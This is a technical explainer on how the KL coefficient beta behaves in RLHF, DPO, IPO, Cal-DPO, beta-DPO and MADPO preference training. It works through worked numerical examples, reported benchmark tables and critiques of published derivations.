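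In the example where 80% of annotators prefer A to B, the reward model scores A 1.39 higher. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by $4^{10}$, about a million. Doubling all the scores raises this factor to $4^{20}$, about a trillion, and halving $\beta$ to 0.05 has the same effect. $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the scores. Two teams can both report $\beta=0.1$ and apply very different penalties relative to their scores if one of them has rescaled its reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

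A team can avoid the problem by setting a target KL divergence from the reference policy instead of a fixed $\beta$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives typical PPO settings in which $\beta$ starts at 0.05 and a controller adjusts it during training to keep the KL divergence near 6. If the team doubled the reward model's scores, the controller would roughly double $\beta$, and the final policy should hardly change.

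### Reward scale and β in DPO

DPO's reward has no free scale, because the Bradley-Terry model ties each reward margin to a preference probability. If annotators prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, the implicit margin has to be 1.39 whatever the value of $\beta$. That margin is $\beta$ times the gap between the two responses' policy-to-reference log-ratios, so the gap has to be 2.77 at $\beta=0.5$ and 13.9 at $\beta=0.1$. This multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by $4^2$, or 16, at $\beta=0.5$ and by $4^{10}$, or about a million, at $\beta=0.1$. Both policies predict the annotators' choices equally well, but if the reference policy produces A and B equally often, then among the times each policy produces one of the two, it produces B about once in 17 at $\beta=0.5$ and about once in a million at $\beta=0.1$.

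In theory, a team can still change $\beta$ after DPO training. The implicit reward of a finished policy $\pi$ is a reward like any other, and the best policy for it under a new coefficient $\beta'$ is

$$\pi'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}.$$

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the exponent 0.2, which turns a factor of $4^{10}$ into $4^2$. Developers can approximate this change while generating text by running both models and mixing their log-probabilities for each next token, with weight $\beta/\beta'$ on the tuned policy and the rest on the reference policy. The match isn't exact because the formula reweights complete responses, while mixing token by token doesn't account for how a response might continue. Running two models also takes more compute during generation, but it lets a team preview several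 values of $\beta$ before training again.

### The DPO gradient and the direction of β

With $g_\theta$ as the log-ratio gap, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta g_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The weight $\sigma(-\beta g_\theta)$ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry loss, and it shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this weight out could cause the model's text to degenerate.

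At the start of training, the gap is zero and the weight is one half, so the coefficient on each pair is $\beta/2$. The table lists this coefficient next to the optimum for the 80% example.

| β | Coefficient at the start | Log-ratio gap at the optimum | Factor on the odds at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.77 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.93 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 13.9 | 1,048,576 |

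A smaller $\beta$ makes the initial gradient smaller but lets the policy end up much further from the reference. Someone who looks only at the initial gradient will wrongly conclude that a large $\beta$ moves the policy more.

Published explanations sometimes reverse the effect of $\beta$. Roitman writes in his introduction to the DPO loss that a large $\beta$ requires a large margin and moves the policy aggressively, while a small one keeps it close to the reference. The derivation implies the opposite. Later in the same chapter, he correctly labels 0.01 "very aggressive" and 0.5 "very conservative" in a table of recommended values, and notes that a very small $\beta$ permits a lot of movement but makes training extremely slow.

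One of his worked examples shows why the first account fails. The chosen response has a log-ratio of 0.8 and the rejected one has −0.3, a gap of 1.1. At $\beta=0.1$ the implicit margin is 0.11 and the loss is 0.64. At $\beta=0.5$ the same gap gives a margin of 0.55 and a loss of 0.46. With the larger $\beta$, the policy has to move less to reach a given margin.

Other wording is merely ambiguous. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a version of DPO that treats preference pairs individually, says that $\beta$ "controls how strongly the policy is encouraged to move away from" the reference policy. A reader could easily take this to mean that a larger $\beta$ produces more movement, which is true of the first gradient but false of the optimum.

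### Early stopping and Adam

Which of the two effects a team sees depends on how long it trains. If each step changes the log-ratio gap in proportion to the gradient, which is a simplification, the gap grows at a rate proportional to $\beta$. The implicit margin is $\beta$ times the gap, so it grows at a rate proportional to $\beta^2$, the same factor that appears in Razin and colleagues' formula for how training spreads. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore makes the margin grow 25 times more slowly.

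In the 80% example, a run at $\beta=0.5$ that stops at a gap of 2 has covered most of the distance to its eventual 2.77. After the same number of steps, a run at $\beta=0.1$ has a gap of only about 0.76, out of an eventual 13.9. The first run has multiplied the odds by 7.4 and the second by 2.1. The run at $\beta=0.1$ needs nearly three times as many steps to reach a gap of 2, and then goes far beyond it. A team that compared the two on a short schedule would wrongly conclude that a large $\beta$ allows more drift.

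Most teams, however, use Adam or one of its variants rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes both quantities equally, so the $\beta$ at the front of the gradient largely cancels. Runs with different values of $\beta$ then start at about the same speed, and those with a large $\beta$ slow down earlier because the weight $\sigma(-\beta g_\theta)$ shrinks sooner. A smaller $\beta$ is therefore more likely with Adam to produce the greater drift that the theory predicts, even in a fairly short run. In the summarization experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, the policies with a low $\beta$ moved furthest, which is consistent with this.

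Adam does not cancel $\beta$ when the loss has a second term. Many recipes add a supervised loss on the chosen responses, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4. Lowering $\beta$ then shrinks the DPO part of the gradient but not the supervised part, so a team may need to retune the weight of the supervised loss whenever it changes $\beta$.

### When every label agrees

The calculations so far assume that some annotators preferred B. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they all prefer A. The Bradley-Terry probability reaches 100% only as the margin goes to infinity, and an infinite margin divided by $\beta$ is still infinite. The optimal policy therefore never produces B at any finite $\beta$, even though the objective still includes the KL penalty.

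The labels for a pair can easily be unanimous just because few people were asked. If 80% of people prefer A and a team asks three of them, all three choose A 51% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't show any disagreement about a pair.

The problem comes from measuring preferences in log odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising one from 50% to 91%, although the first change barely affects how often people prefer the response.

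Two-stage RLHF has the same flaw in theory, because the best-fitting reward is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that it does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels and gives finite margins. If the reward model scores A 3 points above B, the optimal log-ratio gap is 30 at $\beta=0.1$ and 3 at $\beta=1$, so developers can still use $\beta$ to restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Stopping DPO early also keeps the margin finite, but the final policy then depends heavily on the number of steps and the learning rate, and less on $\beta$.

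This is a plausible explanation of why explicit reward models help, but Azar and colleagues did not test it, since none of their experiments includes a two-stage run. As with distillation, the protection disappears if the reward model overfits.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO with IPO, the method it introduces, on problems with a handful of possible responses. In one experiment, the data contain one label for each of three pairs ($a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $a$ over $c$). After 18,000 steps with Adam, DPO gave $a$ essentially all the probability at every value of $\beta$, whereas IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as $\beta$ increased. The paper also reports that DPO reduces the probability of a response that never wins to zero. That would matter in practice, because many responses in a real dataset appear only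 once, and half of those lose. However, the dataset given for this test does not include the response at all. Neither loss would change the weight of a response missing from the data, so the description presumably leaves out a pair.

These small problems exaggerate the effect, because each response has its own weight and only the labels limit it. In a language model, thousands of pairs share the same weights, and pairs with conflicting labels limit one another's margins. A flexible enough network can still fit nearly every label. Razin and colleagues' models ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly after five passes over the data.

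### IPO's fixed target and its price

IPO stands for identity preference optimisation. It replaces the log odds with the preference probability itself, so a response's reward is the probability that it beats a response drawn from the distribution that produced the dataset. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and dividing it by $\beta$ always gives a finite number. For labelled pairs, the method reduces to

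$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(g_\theta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right].$$

IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1 at $\beta=0.5$. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and everyone prefers A, the policy trained with IPO ends up producing A 99.3% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, 73% at $\beta=0.5$ and 51% at $\beta=10$. DPO's optimum is 100% in all three cases. Roitman writes that the margin in DPO also settles at around $1/(2\beta)$, but DPO has no such stopping point for a pair with one label.

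*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the IPO loss as $(\beta g_\theta-\tfrac12)^2$, which has the same minimum as $(g_\theta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. In this form, the target for the implicit margin is always one half. In DPO, that margin corresponds to only a 62% preference, so a $\beta$ that works well for DPO may keep an IPO policy far too close to the reference model. The form also affects training speed. With plain gradient descent, the first step is proportional to $\beta$ in the paper's form and to $1/\beta$ in the other, so anyone comparing results across papers needs to know which one the code uses.

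IPO gives every pair with a single label the same target, whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better, and its loss penalises a gap above the target as much as one below it. When a pair has many labels, the average target reflects how much they disagree. At $\beta=0.1$, an 80% preference gives an average target of 3, which multiplies the odds by 20, compared with 148 for a unanimous preference. With single labels, this averaging happens only to the extent that the network treats similar pairs alike.

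IPO also constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss keeps this ratio near the reference policy's but doesn't keep either response's probability near its original value. Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a response missing from the data can therefore end up with almost any probability, as it can with DPO and distillation.

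### Cal-DPO and the falling probability of chosen responses

*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) aims to control the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, not just their ratio. In the 80% example at $\beta=0.1$, the policy can produce the gap of 13.9 with log-ratios of 5 for the chosen response and −8.9 for the rejected one, or with −10 and −23.9. Both pairs give the correct margin, but the second makes the chosen response 22,000 times less probable than it was before training. When Xiao and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback, the implicit margin kept growing while the chosen responses' implicit reward fell below zero, meaning that these responses had become less probable.

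It is sometimes right for the chosen response's probability to fall. According to the formula for $\pi^*$, a response should become more probable only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average reward for the reference policy's responses to that prompt. If both responses in a pair are worse than this average, the optimal policy makes both less probable. A fall does more harm in mathematics, where the chosen response is often the correct solution.

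Cal-DPO adds a calibration term for each response. With $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ as the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\ell_c-\ell_r)+\Big(\ell_c-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\ell_r+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The targets come from giving every chosen response a reward of ½ and every rejected one −½. At $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response should become $e^5$, or about 148, times more probable than under the reference model, and the rejected one 148 times less probable. The gap between their log-ratios is then 10, twice IPO's target.

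In this loss $\beta$ sets only the targets, because the first term does not contain it. At $\beta=0.1$ the squared terms' initial gradient on each log-ratio is 20 times as large as the first term's, so Cal-DPO is much closer to a regression on fixed targets than to DPO. Lowering $\beta$ increases both the initial gradient and the policy's final distance from the reference, which is a simpler effect than in DPO. Xiao and colleagues found that small values usually worked better and that large ones kept the policy too close to the reference.

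The first four tests in the table used a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback, and their results are accuracies in per cent. The last two rows give win rates for Pythia 2.8B, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over comparisons with the supervised model's responses and the dataset's chosen responses. SLiC's loss drops to zero once the margin is large enough.

| Test | Supervised model | DPO | IPO | SLiC | Cal-DPO |
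|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.1 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 33.7 | 34.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 3.2 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
| ARC (school science) | 58.3 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | – | 64.4 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic dialogue data | – | 64.3 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 69.1 |

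Cal-DPO scores highest in every row. On GSM8K, DPO lowered accuracy by about six points and Cal-DPO raised it by about seven, which fits the idea that making correct solutions less likely harms performance in mathematics. But SLiC, which has no calibration term, came within about a point of Cal-DPO on GSM8K, so that can't be the whole explanation. IPO's finite target brought little benefit here. IPO did better than DPO on GSM8K, about the same on summaries and clearly worse on dialogue.

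Xiao and colleagues also made one comparison with reinforcement learning, training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The average reward, measured by a sentiment classifier, was 0.645 for Cal-DPO, 0.626 for PPO and 0.617 for DPO. The task is narrow and the differences are small, so this is weak evidence that calibration can replace a separate reward model.

The fixed targets are also a limitation in theory. Xiao and colleagues prove that Cal-DPO, DPO and two-stage RLHF share an optimum given enough data and capacity, but the calibration term agrees with $\pi^*$ only if the rewards make $Z(x)$ equal to 1, which rewards of ½ and −½ may not do. The targets can also be impossible to reach. If the reference policy already answers "yes" 40% of the time, no training can make that answer 148 times more probable. Long responses rarely hit this limit because the reference policy gives each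 of them a tiny probability.

### A different β for each pair

A single $\beta$ applies equally to labels from careful experts and careless annotators, so it is natural to vary it across the data. Varying it by prompt fits the theory because the KL-penalised objective can be optimised separately for each prompt. The optimal policy for a prompt then depends on the reward divided by that prompt's $\beta$.

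Varying $\beta$ among pairs from the same prompt can produce contradictory targets. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, so under Bradley-Terry the reward margin between A and C is 2.77. If the first pair has $\beta=0.1$ and the second has $\beta=0.5$, their target gaps are 13.9 and 2.77, which puts A and C 16.6 apart. The target for the pair A and C matches this gap only if that pair's $\beta$ is about 0.17. With any other value, no policy can meet all three targets.

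Datasets with one pair per prompt avoid this conflict. But if each pair also has only one label, $\beta$ has no finite target to set and instead affects the course of training. A larger $\beta$ gives a pair a stronger gradient at first, but one that fades sooner. Methods that adapt the strength of training to the data, such as β-DPO and MADPO, are therefore best understood as ways of deciding how much each pair counts and for how long.

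## How disagreement between the two margins changes the update

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response in a pair 0.4 above the rejected one, while the policy's implicit margin for the same pair is 3. If both margins are log odds, the reward model predicts that 60% of people prefer the chosen response, and the policy predicts 95%. At $\beta=0.1$, the reward model's margin corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 4, which multiplies the reference model's odds of generating the chosen response rather than the rejected one by about 55. The policy's gap is 30, which multiplies those odds by about ten trillion.

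DPO doesn't use the explicit margin. Its weight on the pair is $\sigma(-3)$, about 0.05, or a tenth of what it was at the start of training, so DPO keeps widening the gap, but slowly. The distillation loss and NVIDIA's RPO instead pull the implicit margin back towards 0.4. The table shows how each loss pushes the implicit margin in four cases. A positive number means the push is in favour of the chosen response. The sizes depend on the form of each loss, so only the signs are comparable between columns.

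| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | DPO | Squared distillation | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | +0.05 | −5.2 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.40 | +5.2 | +0.35 |
| −2 | 0 | +0.50 | −4.0 | −0.38 |
| −2 | −2 | +0.88 | 0 | 0 |

RDPO and similar losses subtract a rating gap or an explicit margin from the implicit margin. The pair at the start has an implicit margin of 3, so subtracting 0.4 gives a weight of $\sigma(-2.6)$, about 0.07, compared with about 0.05 under DPO. These losses therefore push slightly harder than DPO to widen the implicit margin. The same 0.4 can widen or narrow that margin, depending on whether the loss treats it as a minimum or a target.

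Narrowing the gap is right only if a margin of 0.4 means a 60% preference. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites supporting evidence from preference models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose with the margin roughly as the logistic function predicts. Overfitting the model or rescaling its rewards would break this match.

The two margins often disagree. *Less is More* (2025) found a weak correlation between implicit margins and those from an external reward model, but a strong one between the implicit margins of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The strong correlation shows that the implicit margin is more than noise, but two small models from one family may make the same mistakes, so it doesn't show which margin is closer to people's preferences.

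Researchers also disagree about what to do with such pairs. *Less is More* gives a pair low priority if either margin is small. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) estimates how much is left to learn from a pair by measuring how far the explicit margin exceeds the implicit one after rescaling. Both methods would skip the pair with an explicit margin of 0.4 and an implicit margin of 3. If the margins were swapped, the first method might still skip the pair, but the second would select it. The methods conflict partly because they can measure the implicit margin in different models. *Less is More* can use a smaller model that has already had DPO training, where a low margin suggests a doubtful label. In the current policy, a low margin may only mean that the policy has not been trained on the pair yet.

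### When the reward model contradicts the label

In the last two rows of the table, the reward model scores the response that the annotator rejected higher than the one the annotator chose. DPO and distillation then move the policy in opposite directions, and DPO's update is strongest when the policy agrees with the reward model. Distillation stops updating the policy on such a pair once the two margins match.

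A reward model often contradicts even the human labels it was trained on. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and found that it still contradicted 25% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and 20% of the Reddit summary pairs. These shares are close to what ordinary disagreement would produce, since *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) lists agreement rates of 73% to 76% for comparable annotation tasks. *RLTHF* then flipped the contradicted labels, ran DPO on the original and flipped versions, and concluded that flipping had corrected more labels than it made wrong.

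*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) focuses on the 10% of pairs with the lowest average margin across several reward models, and assumes most of their labels are wrong. Flipping these labels improved the next reward model, as did using soft labels, which express a preference as a probability rather than a certainty.

But a contradicted label can also reflect a genuine minority view. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked DPO's implicit margins separately for majority and minority preferences. The majority's margins rose during training, while the minority's started negative and fell further. DPO doesn't learn the minority view even though its labels stay in the data, and flipping those labels would remove the view from the data altogether.

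That result can occur even though DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, because many pairs with smaller weights can together push the shared parameters the other way. *FocalPO* (2025) cites evidence that DPO generally fails to correct the pairs it misranks, and argues for putting more emphasis on those it already ranks correctly. If so, DPO's large push on a contradicted label has less effect than the table suggests, which reduces both the harm from a wrong label and the benefit from a correct one.

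### β-DPO sets β from the implicit margin

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) changes how strongly DPO reacts to a pair, without a separate reward model. The researchers first varied the quality gap between the two responses. They used Anthropic's original pairs as the low-gap data, and made the high-gap data by replacing each rejected response with one written by a small supervised model. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate on the low-gap data from 42% to 33%, but a larger $\beta$ helped on the high-gap data.

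They concluded that $\beta$ should rise with the gap in quality, and used the policy's implicit margin to measure that gap. For each batch of 64 pairs, the method takes the average implicit margin $\bar M$, calculated with a fixed $\beta_0$ of 0.1, and sets

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big].$$

The threshold $M_0$ is a moving average of the margins in past batches, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly $\beta$ responds to the difference between a batch's average margin and $M_0$. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $M_0=1$, a batch with an average margin of 1.5 gets $\beta=0.13$, and one with an average of 0.5 gets $\beta=0.07$. Because the threshold moves, $\beta$ depends on how a batch compares with recent ones and does not climb steadily as all the margins grow.

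Before setting $\beta$, the method also discards about a fifth of each batch. It samples the pairs to keep with probabilities that follow a bell curve centred on $M_0$, so it is most likely to drop pairs with unusually high or low margins. Wu and colleagues regard pairs with very high margins as uninformative and those with very low margins as possible labelling errors.

The experiment that motivates β-DPO varied the actual difference between responses, but the formula uses the policy's current estimate of that difference. Evidence in *Less is More* suggests that this estimate may correlate only weakly with an outside reward model's. The pair with an explicit margin of 0.4 and an implicit margin of 3 would count as easy under β-DPO and push $\beta$ up, although the reward model rates the responses as nearly equal.

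### The feedback between the margin and β

Training changes the margin, the margin sets $\beta$, and $\beta$ changes the next training step. It does so through the coefficient on each pair in the DPO gradient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g_\theta)$. Raising $\beta$ increases this coefficient when the implicit margin, $\beta g_\theta$, is below about 1.28 and reduces it when the margin is above that.

Suppose a batch contains well-learned pairs with log-ratio gaps of 20. If β-DPO raises $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.15, the coefficient falls from 0.012 to 0.007, so the method slows down on these pairs, as intended. Now suppose the gaps are −20, so the policy ranks every pair wrongly. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the coefficient from 0.088 to 0.037. Wu and colleagues lower $\beta$ to allow more assertive updates, but the next step on these pairs is less than half as strong. Adam doesn't cancel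 the effect, because its running averages cover many batches with different values of $\beta$.

Pairs that the policy misranks therefore get less help, so their margins stay low and continue to hold $\beta$ down. That is useful if their labels are wrong. When Wu and colleagues compared ways of dropping a fifth of the data, removing the pairs with the largest gradients worked best, and they suspect that many of those pairs had flipped labels. By contrast, Qi and colleagues had found that the tenth of pairs with the lowest margins made a good training set, but they took the margins from a finished model and mostly used synthetic labels.

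The formula can also make $\beta$ negative, which happens when

$$\bar M<M_0-\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=1$, $\beta$ becomes negative when a batch's average margin is more than 1 below the recent mean, $M_0$. The loss then falls as the policy makes the rejected response more probable relative to the chosen one, so the margin drops further and the next $\beta$ may be lower still. Rho (2025) raises this objection in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, but describes the danger as arising when a batch's average margin is negative. A positive average can also make $\beta$ negative, as when $\alpha$ is 1, $M_0$ is 3 and the batch averages 1.5. Rho's formula also leaves $\beta_0$ out of the margin, so at $\beta_0=0.1$ a batch looks ten times further from $M_0$ than it is.

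How often this would happen depends on how much the margins vary. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and $\alpha$ is 1, the average of 64 random pairs falls low enough about once in 30,000 batches. A single pair's margin falls that low 31% of the time, so a method that set $\beta$ separately for each pair would train on nearly a third of the data in reverse.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues fixed the threshold at $M_0=10$ instead of letting it move, and the win rate was 56.8%, close to the 57.1% of the moving threshold. Margins are zero at the start of training, so with this fixed threshold the formula initially gives a negative $\beta$ for any $\alpha$ above 0.1. Elsewhere, though, they report the best results with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.0. Either they used a much smaller $\alpha$ in this test or their code keeps $\beta$ positive through a step that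 is missing from the equations.

### What β-DPO achieved, and why it works on batches

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models on Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the chosen responses. The table gives win rates in per cent for the smallest and largest models.

| Training | 410 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| DPO with changing β | 27.2 | 55.2 |
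| DPO with filtering | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2 | 57.1 |

Filtering helped the small model more, and the changing $\beta$ helped the large one more. The full method raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42.8% to 48.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral 7B.

The main evidence for adjusting $\beta$ by batch comes from mixtures of the low-gap and high-gap data. With 10% high-gap pairs, DPO's win rate was 50.2%. Giving each pair its own $\beta$ lowered it to 49.2%, while sharing one $\beta$ across each batch raised it to 57.7%. With 40% high-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO, 16.8% with a $\beta$ for each pair and 34.9% with a $\beta$ for each batch. Wu and colleagues explain that outliers get extreme values of $\beta$ when each pair has its own, while averaging over a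 batch cancels much of the noise. They also found that the per-pair version spread the margins further apart, as expected from the feedback loop.

But the loop can't be the whole explanation. In further tests, they replaced the implicit margin with scores from an explicit reward model, which stay fixed during training. They used SimPO, a variant of DPO that rewards a response's average log-probability per token and needs no reference policy. With a reward model called ArmoRM, SimPO reached 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The batch version raised this to 54.9%, while the per-pair version lowered it to 49.1%. A second reward model gave the same order with smaller differences. Apparently, even a fixed margin is too noisy to set $\beta$ for a single pair with a linear formula.

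### MADPO weights each pair by its explicit margin

Rho's method, Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO), adjusts each pair separately but avoids changing $\beta$. It first fits an ordinary reward model to the preference pairs. It then runs DPO with every pair's loss multiplied by a fixed weight, so the loss is $-w(h)\log\sigma(\beta g_\theta)$, where $h$ is the explicit margin. The weight is

$$w(h)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma\big(c(|h|)\,h\big)}{\sigma(h)} & \text{if } h>-\tau,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } h\le-\tau.\end{cases}$$

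According to Rho's Proposition 4.1, the best implicit margin for any pair is the explicit margin times a coefficient $c$. This coefficient is above 1 for small margins, exactly 1 at the threshold $\tau$ and below 1 beyond it. The target would then be larger than the explicit margin for close pairs and smaller for clear-cut ones.

The proposition assumes that people choose according to the reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, so both labels occur for each pair in known proportions. The best implicit margin is the log of the ratio of the two labels' weighted frequencies. For a reward-model margin of 1 with $c=2$, a label that agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.20 and occurs 73.1% of the time, while one that disagrees gets 0.44 and occurs 26.9% of the time. Multiplying each weight by its frequency gives 0.881 and 0.119, and the log of their ratio is 2, which matches the proposition.

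A pair with a large margin behaves differently. For example, when the margin is 8, $\tau=7$ and $c=0.5$, the proposition gives a target of 4. The agreeing label gets a weight of 0.98. The disagreeing label has an explicit margin of −8, which is below $-\tau$, so its weight is 1.

| Explicit margin | $c$ | Weight, label agrees | Weight, label disagrees | Target in the proposition | Target from the weights |
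|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.44 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 4 | 7.98 |
| 8, without the cap | 0.5 | 0.98 | 53.6 | 4 | 4 |

Halving the target would require the rare contrary labels to count nearly 54 times as much as usual. The cap at 1 exists to prevent such weights, because they would make training unstable, and it removes almost all of the reduction with them. In general the capped target is

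$$\log\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(-h)},$$

which can't be more than $\ln 2$, about 0.69, below $h$, however small $c$ is. For a margin of 8, it is never below 7.3.

Rho's statement that the target for easy pairs shrinks by a factor approaching the minimum of $c$ is wrong for the method as defined, as the proofs in its appendix show. Proposition 4.1 is stated for every pair, but its proof covers only pairs with margins below $\tau$. The next proof uses the capped weight and correctly shows that a smaller $c$ gives a smaller target, but doesn't calculate how much smaller.

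MADPO can still limit training on easy pairs in another way. With one label per pair, there is no finite target to reduce, and the weight only scales the gradient. For an easy pair whose label agrees with the reward model, the weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so MADPO trains on it at between half and full strength. This regularisation is useful but milder than the theory predicts.

The weights also suggest that, for most pairs, MADPO works largely by ignoring labels that its reward model contradicts, rather than by amplifying the others. An agreeing label can never get a weight above 2, and with $c=4$ the maximum is about 1.42, while a disagreeing label's weight can fall almost to 0. At a margin of 1 with $c=4$, the agreeing label gets 1.34 and the disagreeing one 0.07. However, if the reward model contradicts a label by more than $\tau$, the weight returns to 1, so the labels that look most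 like mistakes count fully.

### Tests of MADPO

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Gemini 3 Flash then compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. It judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The results are net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

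| MADPO against | Lowest net win rate | Highest net win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | +64.8 | +68.0 |
| DPO | +30.9 | +35.0 |
| β-DPO | +2.2 | +11.3 |

The range covers five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. The lead over DPO is large. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of a net win rate can be as high as 3.2 points, so the +2.2 lead over β-DPO could easily be chance, but the +11.3 lead at the highest temperature probably isn't. Rho acknowledges that one dataset and one model family can't establish a general advantage. Also, all the judgments came from a single language model.

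In an ablation, Rho compared partial versions of its method with the untuned Qwen model. DPO's net win rate was 42.0% to 44.9%. Changing only the weights of pairs beyond $\tau$ raised it to 48.3% to 52.4%, and changing only the weights of pairs below $\tau$ raised it to 80.0% to 83.0%. The full method did about as well as the below-$\tau$ version at temperatures of 0.25 and above, and 5.2 points better at temperature 0. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from subtle preferences matters most.

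At $\tau=7$, the setting in several of these tests, a "low-margin" pair can have a predicted preference of 99.9%, so the amplified group includes many obvious pairs as well as subtle ones. It also contains nearly all the labels that the reward model contradicts. Separating the two explanations would require a run that dropped the pairs with contradicted labels and applied ordinary DPO to the rest.

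*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) gives some reason to prefer the second explanation. Its experiments with image generators used four images per prompt and a reward model to label the six possible pairs. DPO worked better on the pairs with the largest explicit margins, and pairs with the smallest margins made it worse. Because the reward model produced every label, the labels never conflicted with its margins, yet small margins still gave a poor training signal. This doesn't settle the matter, because images and summaries differ in too many ways.

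Rho also ran a stress test in which he flipped the labels of pairs with explicit margins above 7, using enough of them to make up 30% of the training data. The gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cap but stayed close to DPO's with it. The test confirms that the cap keeps training stable, but it does not show how good the resulting policy is. That policy would learn the false labels at full DPO strength because the cap sets their weights to 1.

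In the test, the reward model gave one response a probability of more than 99.9% of being preferred in at least 30% of the pairs, on a task where *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* puts human agreement at 76%. Rho fitted the reward model to the same pairs that it later weighted, so the model's margins may partly reflect memorised labels.

### Scoring pairs with a model that has not seen the prompt

One way to keep memorisation from affecting the implicit margins is to compute each pair's margin with a model that was not trained on that pair. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups. They use each pilot to compute the margins for the group left out of its training.

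The explicit margin here comes from annotators, who record how strongly they prefer a response. Call it $s$. A small network compares these strengths with the pilots' implicit margins and gives each prompt a scale $q$ between ½ and 2, meant to be larger where preferences are less predictable. The final policy then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta g_\theta-s}{q}\right).$$

A large $q$ softens the loss on both sides of the required margin $s$ but leaves $s$ unchanged. In an alternative version, $q$ divides only the implicit margin, so with $s=2$ and $q=2$ the policy's implicit margin has to reach 4 instead of 2 to satisfy the same annotation.

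Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison can't determine its prompt's scale. Most of their prompts have only one pair, so the network can only learn from patterns across prompts. The researchers say that $q$ may reflect the pilots' errors as well as real uncertainty.

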